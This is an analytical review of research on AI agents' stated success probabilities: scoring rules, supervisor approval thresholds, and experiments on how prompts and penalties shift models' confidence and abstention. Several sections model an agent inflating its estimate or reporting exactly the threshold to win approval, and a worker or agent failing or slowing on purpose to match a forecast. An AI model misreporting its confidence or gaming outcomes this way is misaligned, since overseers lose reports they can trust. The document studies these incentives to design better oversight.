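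A question about passing a cutoff can fail this test. In Pęski and Stewart's example, an exam asks the same multiple-choice question four times, with the same four options. Suppose the most likely answer has a 40% chance of being right. Giving it every time yields an expected score of 1.6, but only a 40% chance of getting at least one right. Giving four different answers guarantees a score of exactly 1. Someone who can earn enough by reporting a high chance of at least one correct answer would choose the second strategy, lowering their expected score. By the same reasoning, an agent that submits four patches for a bug might vary them too much if its accuracy reward depends on its reported chance that at least one works.

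When a nearly correct answer earns partial credit, such as half the prize, the answer with the highest expected earnings may not be the one most likely to be fully correct. Pęski and Stewart prove that, for a broad class of such problems, no payment can reward truthful estimates of the probability of being fully correct without distorting some choices. They suggest asking instead for the person's expected earnings, or how much they expect to lose compared with the best possible choice. The proof shows only that a distortion exists for some beliefs, and it could be rare or small.

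A large enough reward for the task can sometimes prevent the distortion. Someone who reports how much better they expect to do in the second half of a test could raise that number by doing badly in the first half. Pęski and Stewart show that this isn't worthwhile if the reward for correct answers is large enough compared with the reward for the report.

Their model assumes that people's choices don't change the facts they are uncertain about, which seems to exclude an agent that can make itself fail. Redefining the uncertain fact often solves this problem. For example, the agent's choice of patch affects whether the bug gets fixed, so the uncertain fact can instead be which patches would fix it, which the choice doesn't affect.

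### Inflating an estimate to win approval

An approval reward makes the number itself valuable. Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026), in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, modelled an agent that reports its chance of success and may act only if a supervisor's rule approves. Let $w_C$ be the weight on accuracy, $w_A$ the weight on approval and $q(r)$ the chance of approval after a report of $r$. If an approved task is worth 1, the part of the expected reward that depends on the report is

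$$-w_C(r-p)^2 + w_A\,q(r)$$

Suppose first that the chance of approval equals the estimate, so $q(r) = r$. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$r = p + \frac{w_A}{2w_C}$$

With $w_C = 1$ and $w_A = 0.2$, the agent adds 10 points to its estimate for every task, up to a maximum of 100%, so it reports 70% when its estimate is 60%. Reports below 100% still rank the tasks in the same order as the estimates, and a programmer who knows the weights can subtract the inflation. If an approved task earns a reward only when it succeeds, approval is worth 0.6 on average for a task estimated at 60%, and the inflation falls to 6 points.

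A fixed threshold has a different effect. Suppose the programmer approves every estimate of at least 75%. An agent with a lower chance can report honestly and get nothing for approval, or report exactly 75% and pay for the inaccuracy. It does better to report the threshold $r_{\min}$ whenever

$$w_A > w_C(r_{\min} - p)^2$$

For the agent with a 60% chance, the right-hand side is only 0.0225 when $w_C = 1$.

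| Value of approval ($w_A$, with $w_C = 1$) | Inflation when approval rises with the estimate | True chances that the agent reports as 75% under the fixed threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.5 points | 65% to 75% |
| 0.04 | 2 points | 55% to 75% |
| 0.20 | 10 points | 30% to 75% |

Under the threshold reward, an agent that values approval at 0.20 reports 75% whether its chance of fixing a bug is 35% or 70%. Subtracting a constant from its reports can't recover the difference. A cluster of estimates at the threshold, with few just below it, would suggest this behaviour, whereas steady inflation leaves no such gap.

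Past results can reveal inflation, but it takes many of them. Under Lovén and colleagues' formula, about 600 results are enough to detect a 10-point exaggeration with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm and at most a 5% chance of a miss. A 5-point exaggeration takes about 2,400. These are upper bounds, and a sharper test might need fewer results, but the number would still grow with the inverse square of the exaggeration.

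A supervisor who knows the weights can allow for the exaggeration by raising the threshold. Suppose the programmer wants to approve only bugs with at least a 75% chance of success, and approval is worth 0.04 to the agent. The programmer should set the threshold at 95%, because the agent gains from exaggerating by up to 20 points but no more. The programmer then approves the right bugs, even though many of the stated probabilities are wrong. This stops working when the agent values approval too highly. If approval is worth 0.20, even a 100% threshold would let through bugs with a 55% chance. A 75% standard is enforceable only if accuracy counts at least 16 times as much as approval. The method also requires every task to be worth the same to the agent.

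The model scores every report against an outcome, even when the task isn't approved. In practice, a bug that the agent never attempts has no result to score. If only approved tasks counted, an agent that raised its estimate from 60% to 75% to get approval would face an expected penalty of 0.26, which it could have avoided by reporting 60% and being rejected. It would exaggerate only if approval were worth more than 0.26.

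### Helpful, calibrated and always approved

Lovén and colleagues' main theorem is that no agent can be maximally helpful, calibrated and fully autonomous if some tasks are so hard that even the best action's chance of success is below the approval threshold. An agent is maximally helpful if it chooses the action with the highest task reward, calibrated if it states the true chance of success for each action, and fully autonomous if it always gets approval.

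The proof is short. Suppose the best fix for the login bug has a 60% chance and the threshold is 75%. An agent that proposes this fix and states its true chance doesn't get approval. It can have any two of the properties:

- It can propose the best fix, report 60% and wait for permission.
- It can propose the best fix, report 75% and go ahead.
- It can propose something safer, such as adding an error message with an 80% chance of working, report 80% and go ahead.

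If three in ten bugs are too hard in this sense, a helpful and calibrated agent gets approval for at most 70% of the bugs. This follows almost immediately from the definitions. The formulas for inflation are more informative about incentives, because they can be used to work out how much an agent would exaggerate and when it would stop.

The theorem assumes that the supervisor can't observe the true chances and fixes the approval rule in advance. The formulas for inflation also assume that the agent knows its chances exactly. Lovén and colleagues present the analysis as a simplified way to find which reports a reward favours, not as a description of how a model thinks. They also report an experiment with openly available models in which the predicted inflation appeared. But most models already overestimate their chances when no approval is at stake, so an inflated estimate in a system with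 an approval rule could come from the rule or from this existing tendency.

The theorem requires an agent to report the true chance of success for each action. The usual definition of calibration also accepts an agent that reports its average success rate for every task, and under that definition the impossibility disappears. If half the bugs have a 60% chance of being fixed and half have a 95% chance, an agent could report 77.5% for all of them, choose the best fix every time and always clear the 75% threshold. An audit that checks only the usual kind of calibration wouldn't reveal that the threshold had stopped screening out the harder bugs.

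Lovén and colleagues propose two remedies, both of which keep the agent helpful and calibrated but give up some autonomy. The first is commitment, where the supervisor decides in advance which tasks the agent may do alone and sends the rest to a person or a more capable system. This keeps the value of the hard tasks if whoever receives them can do them well. It also requires a way to enforce honest reports, which the paper assumes rather than derives. Without enforcement, the agent has the same reason as before to overstate its chances of success.

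The second remedy is to have one part of the system do the work and another part, a critic rewarded only for accuracy, estimate the chance of success. The critic isn't rewarded for approval, so it has no incentive to exaggerate. It also can't fail on purpose to make its forecast come true, because it doesn't do the work. However, it has to predict the worker's success as well as the worker can, and the separate estimators in Kaddour and colleagues' experiment, for example, judged patches poorly.

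Another approach comes from research on forecasts that guide decisions. According to Lovén and colleagues, Yiling Chen and colleagues showed in 2014 that a decision maker can restore honesty by sometimes choosing at random, so that every option has some chance of being chosen, and adjusting the scores for how likely each choice was. This works only when the decision maker controls the forecaster's whole reward, so it fails if the forecaster values doing the task for its own sake, because the adjustment can't change that part of the reward.

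### Workers who forecast their own time

When one person does the work and another forecasts it, the two can also collude. In *Predicting Your Own Effort*, Bacon, Chen and colleagues (2012) studied a worker who knows something about how long a task will take and shares information with a manager, who makes the official forecast of the completion time. The worker then decides how hard to work, and can go slower than full effort allows but not faster. The researchers wanted a score that would make the worker share information honestly, make the manager report the expected time, reward full effort and leave the pair nothing to gain by colluding.

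A scheme at IBM prompted the research. Since 2009, managers there had recorded predictions of how much effort software tasks would need, and the company recognised those with the best scores. The scheme had none of the four properties. Data from the scheme suggested some collusion between workers and managers, but much of it was self-reported, so Bacon and colleagues drew no strong conclusions.

Simple scores go wrong in an obvious way. If the manager's score depends only on the squared error and the worker's score rises with the predicted time, the worker has a reason to hide good news. The two can also agree on a generous forecast, after which the worker slows down to match it. Bacon and colleagues showed that both scores need to reward accurate forecasts, and that the worker's score and the pair's combined score must never rise when the work takes longer. One suitable score, for an actual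 time $t$, a predicted time $m$ and a maximum time $T$, is

$$-2Tt + 2tm - m^2$$

Suppose the maximum is 10 hours, the forecast is 8, and the worker could finish in 5. Under squared error alone, the worker loses 9 points by finishing in 5 hours and none by waiting until hour 8. Under this score, the worker gets −84 for finishing in 5 hours and −96 for waiting. Finishing in 5 hours after an accurate forecast would have scored −75. As with Damani and colleagues' reward, the points for doing the task well have to outweigh any the worker could gain by making the outcome fit the forecast.

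The scoring also affects which subtasks the worker in this model chooses to forecast separately. If scores can never be negative, the worker always gains by forecasting independent subtasks separately, because each forecast brings another reward. These extra forecasts don't improve accuracy, since finishing one independent subtask doesn't help to predict the next. To prevent this, Bacon and colleagues allowed negative scores for subtasks and added a bonus for finishing the whole task. With a suitable setting, the worker forecasts subtasks separately only when their times are related closely enough that finishing one helps to predict the next. In their simulations with three subtasks, stronger relationships led to more separate forecasts.

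Rewarding low Brier loss can also affect how many success estimates an agent makes, even when each one is honest. Suppose a bug fix has ten steps, each with an independent 95% chance of success, and the agent attempts every step even if others fail. A single honest forecast that all ten will succeed has an expected Brier loss of 0.24. Honest forecasts of the individual steps have an expected loss of 0.0475 each, or 0.475 in total. If the reward depends on the average loss, the agent gets the most reward by splitting the task into as many easy steps as it can. If the reward depends on the total, the agent does best with a single forecast. Neither reward takes into account which method gives the programmer better information.

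Rewarding forecasts made midway creates further loopholes. If the reward depends on the forecasts' average accuracy, a worker can make many of them just before finishing, when the completion time is almost certain. If forecasts are required at fixed intervals, the worker might slow down to fit in another one. Weighting forecasts by how long they stand could reward working slowly on the parts that are easiest to predict. Bacon and colleagues left this problem unsolved, and it would also affect any reward that averages the accuracy of a coding agent's midway estimates.

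## Whether a reward described in the prompt moves the stated number

Describing a reward in the prompt has had little effect on language models' average forecasts of outside events. The effect on a model's estimate of its own success is less clear. Barkan and colleagues, for example, warned models that failure would be costly but didn't test the same prompt without the warning. Even a clear effect would be hard to interpret, because it isn't obvious what a reward means to a model that will never receive it.

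### What a described reward can mean to a model

Suppose the programmer promises the coding agent $100 for an accurate estimate of its chance of fixing the login bug. The agent has no bank account, and the promise doesn't change its parameters the way a reward in training would. Yamin, Tang and colleagues point out in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) that it is difficult to give a model a credible incentive in a simulated task. Researchers can usually assume that people prefer more money to less, but it's hard to justify assuming that a model values any particular payoff.

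The promise could still change the estimate, because any text in the prompt can affect what the agent writes. The agent might act as if it wants the $100, even if it doesn't want anything, because developers train models to follow instructions and a description of a payoff also describes a goal. If so, its estimates should move to whichever number earns the most under the stated rule, and move again if the rule changes.

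The agent may also imitate people. Its training data includes text by people with money at stake, and mentioning a payment may make the agent write more like them. Its estimates would then shift as theirs do, even if the stated rule rewards a different estimate. A promise of $1,000 might also shift its estimates more than a promise of $1, although the same estimate earns the most in both cases.

The agent could also treat the promise as an instruction about style. It might take "I'll pay for accuracy" to mean "be careful", or "I'll pay if you fix this" to mean "sound sure of yourself". If so, asking for caution or confidence without offering payment should have about the same effect.

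These readings predict different estimates for some rewards but not for others.

| Reward described in the prompt | If the agent pursues the payoff | If it imitates people | If it follows a style cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty equal to the squared error | No change, if it already states its best estimate | More cautious estimates | More cautious estimates |
| Penalty equal to the plain distance from the outcome | 0% or 100% every time | Much the same as with the squared error | Much the same as with the squared error |
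| Payment for completing the task | No change in the estimate, perhaps more effort | Higher estimates, as in a sales pitch | Higher estimates, if the wording suggests confidence |

If a squared-error penalty has no effect, the agent may already have been reporting honestly, or it may have ignored the penalty. A rule that rewards a dishonest number is a better test of whether the agent pursues payoffs. The last two readings are harder to tell apart, since under both, wording would matter more than arithmetic.

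### A tip for extreme forecasts

One of the 38 prompts that Schoenegger and colleagues tried on forecasting questions offered a reward of this kind: "You'll earn a $100 tip for a perfect forecast (0% or 100%)." The tip fell by $2 for each percentage point away from the nearer extreme, reaching zero at 50%. Taken literally, the amount depends on the forecast and not on what happens, so it is an approval reward rather than an accuracy reward.

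A model might instead assume that it gets the tip only if its forecast is on the right side of 50%. Extreme forecasts would still earn the most. For an event with a 60% chance, a forecast of 60% would earn $12 on average, and a forecast of 100% would earn $60. A model that cared only about the tip would therefore answer 0% or 100% to every question.

The four models did not come close to this. Their forecasts were on average 13.4 points from 50% with the control prompt and 16.0 points with the tip. On the literal reading, this raised their average tip from about $27 to $32 out of a possible $100. A model that gave the tip a little weight and accuracy much more could produce such a shift, but prompts that offered no reward produced similar shifts. The average distance was also 16.0 points when the prompt asked the model to consider a similar past event, and 16.2 when it asked how things would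 differ if some past outcome had changed.

Three other prompts mentioned a score or personal stakes. The scoring-rule prompt explained that "a Brier score is computed" to assess the forecast's accuracy, and defined the score. It offered no reward for a good score, and Schoenegger and colleagues classified it as information, not an incentive. The high-stakes prompt said the forecast was extremely important to the user and ended, "please do not let me down on this!" A shorter emotional prompt said the forecast was very important to the user's career.

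| Prompt | Average forecast | Average distance from 50% | Change in Brier score (lower is better) | Rough 95% interval for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 45.3% | 13.4 points | – | – |
| Tip | 45.8% | 16.0 points | +0.006 | −0.005 to +0.017 |
| Scoring rule | 45.3% | 14.8 points | +0.006 | −0.005 to +0.017 |
| High personal stakes | 45.1% | 14.2 points | +0.004 | −0.007 to +0.015 |
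| Emotional appeal | 46.1% | 13.4 points | +0.004 | −0.008 to +0.016 |

The average forecast under each of the four prompts was within one percentage point of the control. Brier scores rose slightly under all four, meaning accuracy was slightly worse, but no increase was statistically significant, and the largest was 1.2 standard errors from zero. In a simpler analysis that didn't adjust for differences between questions and models, the increases shrank to 0.002 for the tip and the scoring rule and to zero for the two appeals. The prompts may therefore have had no effect on accuracy.

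The Brier scores alone would be weak evidence that the forecasts hadn't moved. If a set of forecasts is calibrated, raising every one by 10 points adds only 0.01 to the Brier score, which is about the smallest change this experiment could have detected. The average forecast is a more sensitive measure of a general rise or fall. The difference between the averages under two prompts has a margin of error of about 3 points if the forecasts are treated as separate samples, and comparing answers to the same questions should make it smaller. If a reward had moved these models' forecasts by 5 points in the same direction, the change would probably have been visible in the averages.

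Averaging could have hidden effects in opposite directions. If a tip raised one model's forecasts by 5 points and lowered another's by the same amount, the average across the two models would stay the same. The average distance from 50% would show whether forecasts became more extreme overall, but not whether they moved toward the extremes on some questions and toward 50% on others.

The appeals to personal stakes may also have made some models less likely to answer. The researchers could compare the tip prompt with the control on 391 of the 400 combinations of question and model, but the high-stakes prompt on only 360, because the models gave no forecast in the other cases. Only the prompt that invited models to abstain had fewer comparisons. However, a prompt that told models not to be influenced by initial values, and did not mention stakes, also had fewer comparisons than most, at 368.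 If the missing questions were unusually hard, the remaining forecasts would slightly misrepresent the high-stakes prompt's effect.

These results come from 2024 models forecasting events such as bankruptcies and rocket launches. A prompt incentive could have little effect on such forecasts but a larger one on a model's estimates of its own success. A model has nothing to gain from an optimistic forecast of a rocket launch, but optimism about its own work might make a coding agent appear more useful. Estimates of a model's own success are also often far too high, which leaves more room for an incentive to lower them than in the event forecasts, which averaged close to 50% without any incentive.

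### Telling newer models how they will be scored

Yamin and colleagues tested the effect of a stated scoring rule on three newer AI models, GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout. They gave the models short descriptions of patients and asked for the probability of heart disease, diabetes, fever or colic. The heart disease and diabetes cases came from real patient data, and the fever and colic cases came from an expert's models of childhood illness. Each AI model answered all 200 cases in each set five times.

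One version of the prompt asked only for the probability. The other began with the word "IMPORTANT", told the model that its answer would be scored with a squared-error rule, explained the rule, and asked for its best estimate. The researchers compared the difference between the two prompts' answers with how much a model's answers ordinarily varied when it was given the plain prompt repeatedly. Both columns are in percentage points, averaged over the four sets of cases.

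| Model | Variation with the plain prompt | Difference between the two prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 11.0 | 10.8 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 8.9 | 7.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 9.1 | 9.5 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 9.7 | 21.8 |

Mentioning the scoring rule changed the answers of GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 no more than asking again did, but it changed Llama 4 Scout's answers much more. The gap was widest on the diabetes cases, where Llama's answers to the plain prompt varied by 4 points but differed from its answers to the scoring-rule prompt by 25.

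The figures in the last column come from squaring each difference, averaging the squares and taking the square root, so they don't show whether the estimates rose or fell. They also don't show whether Llama became more accurate, since a 25-point change might have corrected a large error or introduced one.

This measure could also miss a small but consistent shift in the other models' answers. If chance alone makes two answers differ by about 10 points, a consistent 5-point shift raises the typical difference only to about 11. Averaging the signed differences would reveal such a shift much more clearly, because the random differences would largely cancel over hundreds of cases.

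The comparison is also rough because, with high reasoning, GPT-5's answers differed less between the prompts than they varied within one. That couldn't happen if the answers were independent and both figures were calculated the same way. The results therefore rule out a very large shift for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 but don't show exactly how large a smaller shift could be.

Llama's large shift might have little to do with the scoring rule, since the prompt also added a warning of importance and a request for a best estimate. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) found that larger models' stated confidence was more stable when the wording of the request changed. Llama 4 Scout is much smaller than DeepSeek-R1, so a plausible explanation is that it is more sensitive to wording in general. Testing this would require a prompt with the same emphasis and about the same length but no scoring rule.

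Yamin and colleagues also wrote a version of the prompt that used the plain difference instead of the squared one, but their comparison of prompts covers only the squared-error version. Comparing the two would be a good test because they are worded almost identically but have very different best answers. For a patient with a 70% chance of heart disease, a model that tries to maximize the payoff should answer 70% under the squared rule and 100% under the plain one. A model that treats both rules only as cues to be careful should give about the same answer under each.

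### Practising with two scoring rules

*REHEARSE* (2025) compared two such rules in a different setting. Models played 50 rounds of a game that scored their stated confidence, and the record of the game then went into the prompt before the real questions. One version used a logarithmic rule, under which a model gets the best expected score by reporting its actual confidence. In the other, a right answer earned $c - 1/k$ and a wrong answer lost the same amount, where $c$ is the stated confidence and $1/k$ is the confidence a guesser would have with $k$ equally likely options.

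The paper describes both rules as strictly proper, but the second isn't, for the same reason as a linear penalty. If a model has a chance $p$ of being right, its expected score is

$$p\left(c-\frac{1}{k}\right)-(1-p)\left(c-\frac{1}{k}\right)=(2p-1)\left(c-\frac{1}{k}\right)$$

The expected score rises steadily with the stated confidence $c$ whenever the probability of being right, $p$, is above a half. For a question with four options and a 70% chance of being right, reporting 70% gives an average score of 0.18, and reporting 100% gives 0.30. To maximize its expected score, a model should report 100% for every answer to which it assigns a more than 50% chance of being right.

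If the models had done this on the real questions, practising with the second rule would probably have made them much worse calibrated. Models did better with the logarithmic rule in 11 of 16 comparisons, but the average differences were only 0.011 in expected calibration error and 0.007 in Brier score, both within the normal variation between runs. The rules' opposite recommendations had little effect on the confidence the models later stated.

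This is some evidence against the idea that models work out which number earns the most and report it. It isn't conclusive, because the score belonged to the practice game and the models had no stated reason to maximise it afterwards. The record also showed them how often they had been right, which could improve their calibration under either rule without acting as an incentive.

### Praise for caution or competence

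A reward can also be praise. In *Do LLMs Know They're Being Tested?*, Ahmed, Zaman and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-OSS-20B, an openly available model from OpenAI, arithmetic and calendar problems. One prompt praised caution and rewarded the model for hedging when it was uncertain, while another praised competence and rewarded confident, concise answers. They ran each prompt 24 times at each of two levels of reasoning.

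| | Caution praised | Competence praised |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, medium reasoning | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| Correct answers, high reasoning | 79.2% | 66.7% |
| Answers with hedging words | 12.5% to 16.7% | 4.2% |

Here hedging means using words such as "unsure" or "probably". The model never gave a probability, so the experiment can't show whether praise changes a success estimate or its calibration.

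With so few runs, even the difference in hedging is uncertain. Seven of 48 answers were hedged when the prompt praised caution, compared with two of 48 when it praised competence. A difference at least this large would occur by chance about 16% of the time. The 12.5-point difference in accuracy at high reasoning amounts to three answers, and a rough 95% interval runs from 12 points worse to 37 points better. An experiment of this size could reliably detect only accuracy differences of about 30 points or more.

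Ahmed and colleagues also counted confident errors, which the model stated without hedging or refusing, and found four when the prompt praised caution and eight when it praised competence. They interpret the difference as a change in the mix of errors. The counts appear to come from the high-reasoning runs, in which the model made five errors in total with the caution prompt and eight with the competence prompt. If so, nearly all the errors were confident with either prompt, and the model made fewer confident errors with the caution prompt mainly because it made fewer errors overall.

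Praising caution also made the model's hidden reasoning about 550 characters longer. The extra reasoning didn't improve accuracy at the medium setting, though an instruction to be careful could make a model check its work and so answer more questions correctly, even if its confidence stayed the same.

These prompts describe how the model should sound as well as what earns praise, so they almost inevitably fit the style explanation. There was also no neutral prompt, so even a reliable difference wouldn't show whether praise for caution increased hedging or praise for competence reduced it. A prompt that asked for caution without offering praise would have separated the effect of the instruction from that of the reward.

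Other evidence suggests that tone can change stated confidence even without a payoff. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on eight tasks. Attitude cues in the prompt consistently raised the models' stated confidence and weakened its link to their internal probabilities. An instruction to match stated confidence to those probabilities had no significant effect on either.

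A request for accuracy therefore had less effect than the tone of the prompt. This is easier to explain if the models were following style cues than if they were pursuing a goal. The finding may not hold for larger models, though, because the models tested were small and GPT-5's answers in the medical experiment seemed less sensitive to wording than Llama's.

### Payment for success

The rewards discussed so far are mostly for the forecast or the way the model answers. A programmer is more likely to offer a reward for getting the work done. Such a reward would also be a useful test, because it pays the same whatever number the agent states. If promising $100 for a working patch raised the agent's estimate from 70% to 85% but didn't change its success rate, trying to earn the $100 wouldn't explain the higher estimate. The agent might instead be imitating a contractor's sales pitch, or assuming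 that a higher number would help it get the job.

If the promise also made the agent work harder and fix more bugs, a higher estimate might be correct, even one made before the attempt.

Researchers began studying promised tips after a social media post claimed that they produced better answers. *The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts* (2024) tested how they affected the performance of GPT-3.5 and three sizes of Llama 2, which are now several generations old. One version of the prompt said that the user wouldn't tip, and others promised $1, $10, $100 or $1,000 for a perfect response. Adding a success estimate to this design would help to separate the readings, because the same estimate earns the most whatever the size of the tip. If the estimate rose steadily with the tip, that would suggest imitation, though it could also reflect a prediction that the model would put in more effort for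 more money.

The tip in that design depends on the response, whereas the tip in the forecasting experiment depended on how extreme the forecast was, so a finding about whether one works doesn't automatically apply to the other. A model promised a payment might answer more carefully but state the same probability of being right, or state a higher probability without answering any better.

Some prompts reward both success and accuracy by asking the model to bet. In a pilot study, *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (2025) gave models a fictional currency, told them to maximise it, and kept a running score in the prompt. The models gave a yes-or-no judgment and chose how many coins to stake on it. They were slightly more accurate than with an ordinary prompt, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

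The size of the bets was more informative. Judgments backed by at least 40,000 coins were right about 99% of the time, while those with very small bets were much less reliable. The models could therefore use a described payoff to separate their safer judgments from their riskier ones, even though the coins were worthless.

This doesn't show that the payoff gave them better information about their chances. The ordinary prompt asked only for a judgment, so asking for a probability might have revealed the same distinction as the bets. A fair test would compare the bets with stated probabilities for the same judgments, with and without the promise of coins.

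The bets also don't establish that the models were trying to win coins. At even odds, a player maximizing expected winnings would bet as much as possible on any judgment more than 50% likely to be right. Betting less on doubtful judgments makes sense for a player who wants to avoid going broke, but a model imitating a sensible gambler would do the same.

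## Whether systems act on their estimates when errors cost something

A penalty for mistakes should change which tasks an agent takes on, but not the probability of success it states. Suppose the programmer pays the coding agent 1 for a working fix, charges it $L$ for a broken one, and pays nothing if it declines. If the agent has a chance $p$ of fixing the bug, an attempt earns, on average,

$$p - (1-p)L$$

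Declining earns zero, so the agent should attempt the bug when

$$p > \frac{L}{1+L}$$

With a penalty of $L = 3$, the threshold for accepting is 75%. An agent with an 80% chance of success expects to gain 0.8 − 0.2 × 3, or 0.2, and should accept. With a 60% chance, it expects to lose 0.6 and should decline. A penalty of 1 puts the threshold at 50%, and a penalty of 99 puts it at 99%. The bug is equally hard in each case, so the agent's honest estimate stays the same unless it works more carefully when more is at stake.

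The rule leads to good decisions only if the estimate is accurate. An agent that states 80% when its real chance is 60% will accept the bug at $L = 3$ and lose 0.6 on average, even though it follows the rule. Losses can therefore come from an inflated estimate or from ignoring a sound one. To tell which, researchers also need to know whether the agent would have succeeded on the tasks it declined.

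### Nine contracts in a row

In the second of their three experiments, Barkan and colleagues cast each model as a software contractor and offered it nine Python tasks, one after another. Correct code earned $1 and incorrect code cost $1, so a model would maximize its average profit by accepting tasks when its chance of success was above 50%. In a single reply, the model stated its chance of success and then accepted or declined the task. If it accepted, it wrote the code and learned the result. The whole history stayed in the conversation.

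The researchers drew the tasks from 271 problems that all the models had solved and 193 that all of them had failed. Two models released later used a slightly adjusted set. Each model worked through all 512 (2⁹) possible sequences of nine solvable or unsolvable contracts, so half the contracts at every position were solvable. Accepting or declining every contract would earn nothing on average, while perfect judgment would earn $0.50 per contract.

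After some failures, Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted far fewer contracts, and by the fifth it was accepting about half. Its average estimate fell much less and remained far too high, so the estimates alone would not have shown most of the change. GPT-4.1's estimates and decisions barely changed, and its profit stayed near zero. Like Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 became much more profitable, but Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model.

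Most of the extra profit came from declining more often, and little from better discrimination. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's AUROC didn't improve. Declining more often can raise profit because the model stops accepting the contracts it already ranked lowest. If it accepts only the better-ranked half and succeeds on 75% of those, it earns $0.25 per contract offered, compared with nothing if it accepts them all.

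Barkan and colleagues concluded that the decisions were roughly rational given the inflated estimates. They grouped the decisions by how much money the model had made so far, then found the threshold in each group that best separated accepted contracts from declined ones. These thresholds correctly predicted nearly all of each model's decisions.

A model that accepts almost every contract passes this test easily. If it accepts 95% of contracts, a threshold of zero predicts 95% of its decisions. The result is more informative for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which declined about half. However, the model wrote its estimate just before its decision, so it may have chosen the decision to fit the estimate.

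The researchers also used the thresholds to calculate how much each model valued money, and found that every model preferred more money to less. Their formula gives that result for any threshold between 0% and 100%, so it adds no evidence of rationality. The level of the threshold does indicate a model's attitude to risk. With equal stakes, a threshold of 80% means that losing a dollar counts four times as much as gaining one, since 0.8 × 1 equals 0.2 × 4. By this measure, all the models were averse to risk.

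A high threshold could also be a correction for overconfidence. If half the contracts a model rated at 80% have failed, it should decline the next one it rates at 80%, even if it is risk-neutral. The prompt encouraged this by telling models to decline contracts they weren't confident about and to treat past failures as a sign of overconfidence. The penalty was always $1, so the experiment shows how decisions changed as models experienced failures, but not whether a larger penalty would have changed them.

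### Raising the penalty

In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of the penalty's size. They let models answer or abstain on three sets of questions, ranging from school mathematics to Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions. A right answer earned 1 point, abstaining earned 0, and a wrong answer lost an amount they varied from 0.1 to 100.

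Neither the models' stated confidence nor their rate of abstention changed much with the penalty for wrong answers. Under the threshold rule, confidence should stay steady because a penalty doesn't make a question harder, but models should abstain more as the penalty grows. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% sure, yet the models still answered almost every question.

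The table shows four of the ten models' scores on Humanity's Last Exam, averaged over penalties of 10 or more. The scores account for the size of the penalty, and a model that always abstained would score zero.

| Model | Average stated confidence | Decisions that fit the stated confidence | Score from the model's decisions | Score with the threshold applied for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 51% | 19% | −0.688 | −0.004 |
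| GPT-5-mini | 67% | 26% | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning | 76% | 12% | −0.610 | −0.033 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | 40% | −0.517 | −0.169 |

With a penalty of 10, a model should answer only if it is at least 91% confident. GPT-5-nano's confidence averaged 51%, and its choices were consistent with its own confidence only about one time in five. For the last column, the researchers made the decisions themselves by applying the threshold to each model's stated confidence, which raised the scores of all ten models.

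All ten scores stayed below zero, though, so never answering would have scored even higher. The threshold can't remove wrong answers given with very high confidence. GPT-4.1-mini, for example, stated an average confidence of 91%, with a calibration error of 84 points.

Wang and colleagues also told the models to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer. This made almost no difference, which counts against the idea that the models just hadn't connected their confidence to the decision. The researchers suggest that the models have learned a strong tendency to answer.

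### Naming the option to abstain

With a penalty for wrong answers, the model has to work out the threshold itself. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, instead told the model the threshold, using a scoring rule proposed by Adam Kalai and colleagues. A right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0 and abstaining earns $t$, so the model should answer when its chance of being right exceeds $t$. The best decisions are the same as with a penalty of $L = t/(1-t)$, so a $t$ of 75% corresponds to $L = 3$.

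The main test gave short factual questions to 12 versions of openly available models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Some prompts included an extra instruction to reply with only an answer or "I abstain". The table gives the average share of questions the models abstained on.

| Prompt | Threshold 50% | Threshold 75% | Threshold 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring rule only | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| Scoring rule and "I abstain" line | 93% | 91% | 92% |

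The extra line raised abstention from 4% to 54% even without a scoring rule, while the threshold had almost no effect. A model that abstains often after reading about a penalty may therefore be responding to the option to abstain rather than to the penalty.

Without the line, abstention fell by 5.5 points as the threshold rose from 50% to 90%, even though it had ample room to increase. Abstention was already so high with the line that it could increase only slightly. Without the line, a model also abstained at one threshold and answered at a higher one on an average of 13.5% of questions. These choices are inconsistent with any fixed belief about the answer, although the stated threshold might have changed what the model believed.

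Moon tested whether these models failed because they didn't know their chances of being right. Moon showed them an answer they had given earlier, told them the probability that it was correct, and asked whether to submit it. If the stated probability is 70%, a model should submit the answer at a threshold of 50% and withhold it at 90%. On a scale where following the rule perfectly scores 1 and ignoring the threshold scores 0, the models averaged 0.04.

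They did better, at 0.18, when the same choice came without any question or answer. Some models also seemed to give their own opinion of the answer about as much weight as the probability they were given, so the test doesn't completely isolate the threshold. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, could compare two given numbers, scoring 0.46 and 0.31 with their own answers in view, but they didn't make the comparison unprompted. When they had to judge their own chances, with the "I abstain" line in the prompt, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased their abstention by only 3.4 and 2.6 points.

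### Confidence without sensitivity to stakes

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) reached what looks like the opposite conclusion in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. They gave GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, a DeepSeek model and a Qwen model 1,000 factual questions with four options each. The models first had to pick an answer, and the researchers measured their confidence from token probabilities. Later the models saw the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain, and a warning that some questions might have no correct answer, although every question had one.

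GPT-4o abstained on 57% of the questions, mostly those where its earlier confidence was low. Each extra 10 points of confidence lowered its chance of abstaining by about 12 points, and it was equally likely to answer or abstain at 77% confidence. Confidence predicted abstention far better than the question's difficulty or wording did.

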